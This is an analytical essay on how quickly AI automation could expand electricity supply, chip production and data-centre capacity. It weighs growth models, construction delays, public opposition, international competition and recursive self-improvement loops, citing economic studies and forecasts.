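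The two sides differ most over how quickly AI takes over tasks. Binder assumes that machines can do everything from the first day. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, but initially take over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, enough to double output in about seven years, and then explodes before 2060 unless some tasks must stay human. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones and Tonetti see these scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

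Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, a doubling time of about two and a half years, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Jones accepts that growth could speed up once machines do nearly everything, but argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

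### Work that extra people can't speed up

Binder's reply works for tasks that need labour. But some steps in a power project mostly need time, and moving workers to them does not speed them up. For example, a wildlife survey that must cover a breeding season takes the whole season, however many people or robots count the birds.

Slow surveys force developers to plan far ahead, but they do not limit how many plants a country can build, because developers can survey a thousand sites at once. If the electricity supply doubled every year and each site needed three years of surveys and consultation, developers would have to start eight times as many surveys each year as they finished. Surveys cost little compared with plants, so a company that expected such growth could risk starting that many.

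A delay matters more after a builder has committed materials, because it then adds to the construction lag, which slows growth in Binder's model. Such delays include the time a transformer spends drying in an oven or a turbine spends on a test stand.

Trials of new technology are the hardest to do in parallel. Engineers need the results of one trial to design the next, and some faults appear only after years of operation. A company could build hundreds of copies before the first had run long enough to reveal such faults, but a flaw in the design would then affect all of them. France has had this problem with its standardised reactors. In 2022 EDF shut about a dozen to check and repair corroded pipes, and nuclear output fell by more than a fifth that year. The risk is greatest when AI has developed better energy technology, because new designs have no operating history.

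Some waits only look like this. For example, a developer might wait a year for a slot at a high-voltage test laboratory because there are too few laboratories, and builders could add more.

### Much more code, few more releases

Software is the best place to look for weak links in practice, because AI tools have spread there fastest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

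With all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code and decide what to publish. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort was 0.25, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

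This counts against Binder's reply in the short run. Developers who saved time writing code could have used that time to review and release it, but releases still rose far less than commits. The gain was growing, though. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer added about 20%, partly because they also help with the stages after writing code. A later generation of tools that reviewed code reliably might raise releases much more.

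The study is observational, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who adopts AI early. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the numbers may not apply outside software. I expect planning tools alone to do worse for power plants, because an AI agent can take over a code review more easily than pouring a foundation.

### People may refuse

A society that could build power plants very quickly might decide not to. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, against opening a completed reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never produced commercial power.

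Local opposition arises at particular sites, where neighbours put up with noise, traffic and lost views while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. AI companies could afford to pay them. If a 1 GW data centre needs 20,000 to 40,000 acres of solar panels, paying landowners and neighbours an extra $10,000 an acre would cost $200 million to $400 million, around 1% of the cost of the data centre and its chips. Robot crews could also work in deserts where few people live.

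Money won't persuade everyone, and AI could also help opponents. A residents' group that can't afford a lawyer now could use AI to check a developer's noise model or draft an appeal. People who had lost their jobs to the companies offering compensation might be less willing to accept it. The governor of Texas stopped approvals for data centres even though the industry was bringing the state billions of dollars in investment.

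Governments could also slow AI itself, for example by limiting the training of more capable models. If they did so while AI could plan but not control robots, power construction would get only the modest gains from planning. A temporary pause would have less effect on how fast the industry eventually grows, because it could grow just as fast once the pause ended. Binder makes a similar point about slow adoption, considering a few years of delay small compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

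### Would another country build anyway?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the construction of an automated industry but doubts that regulation could stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and if the United States held back, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country to stop the construction, and he writes that "someone would say yes." In a Forethought interview he also argues that competition makes restraint unstable.

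The argument is strongest within a single country. A data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so a company that can't build in one state can move to another without losing much. The argument needs several more assumptions to hold between countries.

The permissive country would need access to the technology. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only ASML can supply, and the United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. A few governments together could deny these chips to a small country for years, though probably not to China indefinitely. Similar controls have partly worked for nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them, in part because inspectors can monitor the few facilities that produce the necessary material.

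If a country with 1% of the world's output allowed this growth and all others refused, its output would have to double between six and seven times to match the world's present output. That would take about 12 years on Binder's timetable, and longer for a small country without its own machinery industry. During those years, its rivals could follow its example, as Binder expects, or impose sanctions.

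The profits would also have to be large enough to change other governments' minds. Nuclear power is a useful test because some countries have always allowed it. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum and imported electricity instead, much of it from France, while China and Russia kept building. But the permissive countries did not build enough to make up for the refusals, and the world now connects far fewer new reactors each year than it did in the mid-1980s. Reactors had become expensive, so a country gave up little by refusing them. It would give up far more by refusing an industry that doubled every year or two, especially if that industry also produced weapons.

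Authoritarian governments may find it easier to approve rapid construction, because they can overrule landowners and hold down consumption. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether such a country could lose the race to develop advanced AI and still win the industrial race, according to the episode summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. But these governments can also end a boom. In China, a single change to pricing rules cut solar installations by more than half.

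If some countries refused to allow an automated power industry, it would probably move to others. Preventing it would take an agreement that included the United States and China and controlled the supply of chips.

### What is possible and what is likely

Binder's calculations show what is possible, but his essay gives no probability for an industrial explosion. Jones and Tonetti call their simulations inherently speculative and don't give probabilities either.

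Growth at the modelled rates depends on several conditions: AI must learn to do nearly all physical work cheaply, investors must expect demand to last, and governments must allow the construction. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 22%. They are unlikely to be independent, because cheap and capable robots would make investors more confident and make it harder for governments to refuse permission, which raises the combined chance. If the conditions were only partly met, growth would be slower than the model's but could still be much faster than today's.

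Binder's main estimate assumes a planner who never worries that demand will collapse, but real companies do. Turbine makers plan to expand at roughly half the pace that looks physically possible, and solar panel factories had nearly half their capacity idle in 2024. American aircraft makers came much closer to their limit in the Second World War, when the government took on the risk. Growth could also be faster than the estimate, because robots could probably find quicker production methods than the ones it assumes.

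If a robot industry also grew at half its possible pace, Binder's first doubling of electricity output would take eight to ten years instead of the four or five he estimates. A government that guaranteed demand, perhaps because it feared a rival, could shorten the delay.

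## Would new electricity restart the growth of AI hardware?

In Binder's model, an automated American economy takes four to five years to double its electricity output. AI companies could expand long before that, because data centres use so little of the world's electricity that their consumption could double several times without any increase in total supply. But each doubling would also need more chips, and chip factories take about as long to build as gas plants.

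### Room in the present supply

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, out of a world total of 28,600 TWh. After five doublings they would use about 15,500 TWh, or 54% of the present total. AI's use could grow by a slightly larger factor, because many data centres do other work. The IEA's projections imply that AI-focused data centres used a little under 200 TWh in 2025, which could double six times before reaching half of the present total.

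The table assumes that data-centre electricity use doubles every two years. The last column compares the increase with the growth in world electricity use in 2025, which was about 830 TWh.

| Doubling | Use afterwards | Share of present supply | Increase per year | Compared with world growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 970 TWh | 3% | 240 TWh | 29% |
| Second | 1,940 TWh | 7% | 485 TWh | 58% |
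| Third | 3,880 TWh | 14% | 970 TWh | 1.2 times |
| Fourth | 7,760 TWh | 27% | 1,940 TWh | 2.3 times |
| Fifth | 15,520 TWh | 54% | 3,880 TWh | 4.7 times |

Data centres could complete the first two doublings by taking a larger share of the growth in supply that utilities already achieve. From the third doubling on, they would need more than all of that growth, so either total supply would have to grow faster or other users would have to give up electricity. If each doubling took one year instead, data centres would need more than all of that growth by the second doubling.

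The early doublings therefore depend on local conditions. American data centres used a little over 4% of the country's electricity in 2024, so only about three and a half doublings would bring them to half. In Virginia they already used about a quarter of the electricity in 2023, and two more doublings would take all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites press figures showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

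AI companies could also outbid other users for electricity. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of running an AI chip at about $2 an hour, of which electricity is perhaps 15 cents. If the chip did a professional's work and earned $20 an hour, its owner could pay 50 times the normal price for power and still make a large profit. Aluminium smelters could not pay that much, and together they use roughly 1,000 TWh a year, about twice what the first doubling needs. But 80,000 Hours expects competition to push the price of AI labour down to tens of cents an hour, and AI companies could then no longer pay so much more than everyone else.

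### Would the chips be there?

According to the National Center for Energy Analytics, a 1 GW data centre needs about $20 billion of chips. The gas plant to run it would cost $4 billion to $5 billion at recent prices. A company that has paid for its power supply would therefore still need to spend roughly four to five times as much on chips.

One reader of the first part of Binder's series expected the production of advanced chips to be the main limit on doubling the economy's buildings and machines, and doubted that chip makers could double their output every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost far more than he assumes, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so much, though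 the limit might appear only after several doublings. Binder accepted that his analysis could miss a shortage because it uses broad industry groups, and said he had not studied the issue in detail.

Binder's reply is convincing for an economy that mostly makes steel, machines and robots. In his model, about five cents' worth of data centre replaces a dollar of yearly wages. His reply is much less convincing for the growth of AI, because chips make up most of the cost of a data centre. Even if chips were a small share of the cost, expansion might not be quick. Turbine blades are a small part of the cost of a gas plant, but the whole plant has to wait for them.

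Building more factories at once also becomes harder as growth speeds up. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build. If chip output has to double every four years, the capacity under construction must always equal about 70% of existing capacity. That rises to 1.8 times existing capacity for a two-year doubling and seven times for a one-year doubling. All of these factories would need printing machines from ASML, which sells only a few dozen of the most advanced type a year.

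Three years is a realistic time to build a chip factory. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months. Robots could speed up construction, but engineers must then adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work.

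Chip makers can meet some extra AI demand without new factories by making fewer phone and computer chips, but they have less room to divert output than electricity suppliers have. AI chips made up a little under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so two doublings of AI chip revenue would bring it to about three quarters of the company's present sales.

80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The second figure is higher partly because each new chip does more computing. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew only 50% in 2025, so chips do not appear to have been the slower-growing input that year. Part of the growth in chip production came from moving factory capacity away from other products, which manufacturers can't do indefinitely.

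Plentiful electricity would ease a chip shortage. Companies unplug old chips to make room for new ones when power is scarce, but with spare power they could run both. They could also buy less efficient chips from older factories, which are easier to expand because they do not need ASML's most advanced machines. The Chinese company Huawei already sells systems that make up for weaker chips by using more chips and more electricity.

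### The delay in each feedback loop

Davidson and colleagues compare how long an improvement takes to lead to better AI in each of the three loops they describe. They also guess, ignoring regulation and conflict, how likely each loop is to speed up by itself once AI has fully automated the work.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
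| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ on Earth |

The software loop is the quickest but the least likely to speed up, because software research gets harder as it advances. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, progress would slow down. Chip production looks more likely to speed up because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

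Power plants would fall between the last two rows. A company that ordered a chip factory and an off-grid solar farm on the same day would probably have the solar farm running first, but a gas plant that had to wait for its turbine could open after the chip factory.

A long delay limits growth even when the feedback is strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result R. If R is above 1, a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. If each cycle takes τ years, the growth rate of that improvement can't exceed

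ln(R) / τ

however much money or research effort goes in. When R is 2, an improvement can double no more than once per cycle, which is every three months for a software loop but every three years for one that has to build a chip factory. Burtsev derives the formula for AI research and treats hardware as a separate limit, so applying it to factories is only a rough guide.

### What software could do before the first plant opens

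Suppose AI takes over AI research and a company orders a gas plant on the same day. If the plant takes six and a half years, as in the earlier example, AI developers could train 26 generations of models one after another before it opens. A solar farm that took 18 months would open after the sixth generation. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect a fast software explosion think it would last 3 to 12 months, after which better algorithms would become too hard to find.

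In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, the software loop slows down after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. That is equivalent to doubling hardware ten times, but it would need no new power plants. Data centres could double their hardware only five times before using half of today's electricity supply.

Such a jump would do little for power plants already under construction, because better planning alone hardly speeds up the same crews. The effect on later plants could be much larger, because the new AI systems could work on robots and on chips that need less power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. Conversion would take time, so people would probably build the first plants to open after a software explosion,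 and robots would build the later ones.

The software loop may also stall much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to speed up without more hardware or staff, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025. They probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

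Their main model holds hardware fixed, and they give two reasons why software might need more of it. Researchers need chips to test ideas. One estimate they cite is that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Better algorithms may also pay off only at a larger scale. They illustrate this with an extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T

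where C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A is already larger than T, improving the algorithms further does nothing. Doubling the computing power then quadruples capability, because it also makes use of algorithms that researchers have already found. In that case, new electricity would restart the growth of AI very effectively, provided that chips came with it.

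Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes another possible limit. Running more AI researchers at once may not speed up progress proportionally, because some research has to happen in sequence. Opening new plants would relieve a chip shortage but not this limit.

Burtsev gives an example of how slow hardware growth could hold back better software. He assumes that AI far beyond human ability needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that available computing power doubles every 2.8 years. If the world has twice the computing power needed for human-level AI when the software reaches that level, the hardware takes almost 16 years to meet the higher requirement, while the software is ready in about 12. If computing power doubled every year, the hardware would take less than six years and software would be the limiting factor.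 Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict dates.

### Tenfold growth in 13, 7 or 3 years

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Data centres would go from using an average of 55 GW to 550 GW, about 17% of the world's present electricity. At today's price of $30 billion per gigawatt for data centres and chips, this would cost about $15 trillion, not counting power plants, spare capacity or replacement chips.

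| Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Cost per year | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 13 years | $1.1 trillion | The IEA's forecast for all data centres, which implies nearly 5 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | $2.2 trillion | AI-focused data centres in 2025, which doubled at a rate of once in 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | $4.5 trillion | Binder's fully automated economy, at about 1.2 years |

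The four-year case needs little or no help from AI labour, because it is only slightly faster than what the IEA expects from ordinary investment. The main risks are cancelled projects, weak demand for AI, and memory shortages.

In the two-year case, AI-focused data centres would keep growing at their recent rate for seven years, with each doubling adding twice as much power as the last. Makers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have sustained such a pace before. By the end, though, data centres would be increasing their electricity use by about 1,700 TWh a year, twice the growth in world electricity use in 2025. People could probably build the early power plants, mainly solar farms with batteries, but would struggle to build the later ones without robots.

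A one-year doubling time has a precedent only at single sites, where the record has doubled every seven months. A company can achieve that by moving turbines, crews and chips from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. Sustaining a one-year doubling time worldwide would require nearly full automation of power construction and chip manufacture. The minimum time physically needed to copy solar systems, a few weeks to a few months, would not prevent it. The $4.5 trillion cost might, since it is about 4% of the world's yearly output. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy grows too slowly to pay for it.

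In every case, ten times as much power would run much more than ten times as much AI, because chips would do more computing per watt by then.

### Does each doubling make the next one quicker?

These times assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, tenfold growth would take about ten years instead of 13. If each later one took 25% longer, it would take about 18 years.

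Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic rule that helps estimate which is more likely. If a firm spends its money efficiently, increasing one input by 1% raises output by that input's share of the cost, so 1% more of an input that makes up 10% of the cost raises output by about 0.1%. The table applies this rule to power construction. This assumes that human crews and budgets stay the same and that doubling AI's electricity also doubles the labour AI can supply, which requires the chip supply to grow too. AI's share of the cost includes any robots and equipment that AI-run factories supply.

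| Who builds the plants | AI's share of the cost | Plants built per year after AI's power doubles | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plans and people build | 10% | 7% more | 1.9 times as long |
| AI and robots do half the work | 50% | 41% more | 1.4 times as long |
| AI and robots do everything | 100% | Twice as many | The same |
| AI and robots do everything and improve the technology | Equivalent to 125% | 2.4 times as many | 16% shorter |

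The first row is generous to AI, because planning would bring smaller and smaller gains while crews stayed scarce. Only the last row meets the condition for a cycle that speeds up, and its 125% is illustrative, not measured. In the first three rows, growth can still be fast if investors keep adding money and crews, but the AI labour alone does not make each doubling quicker than the last.

Binder's second doubling is faster than his first even without better technology, because the economy shifts towards machinery and construction. That shift can happen only once, so later doublings would get faster only if production methods improved.

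Growth could also reinforce itself in a second way, through revenue. More capable AI earns more, and the companies spend the income on chips and power. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. At those rates, revenue has grown about 2.3-fold with each doubling of computing power. If the companies could always buy twice as much hardware with twice as much money, this cycle would speed up.

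Shortages can reverse that result. Suppose chips and power are so scarce that doubling spending buys only 70% more hardware. Each doubling of computing power then raises yearly hardware purchases by about 90%, just short of the doubling that steady growth requires, so growth slows. New power plants could end the slowdown if electricity was the scarce input. This calculation also overstates the effect of computing power, because some of the revenue growth came from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet measured how strong the cycle is.

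*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback in a simulation based on recent trends in AI. Simulated growth approaches infinity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. No real industry could grow without limit, and the gas plant in the earlier example would not open within those six years.
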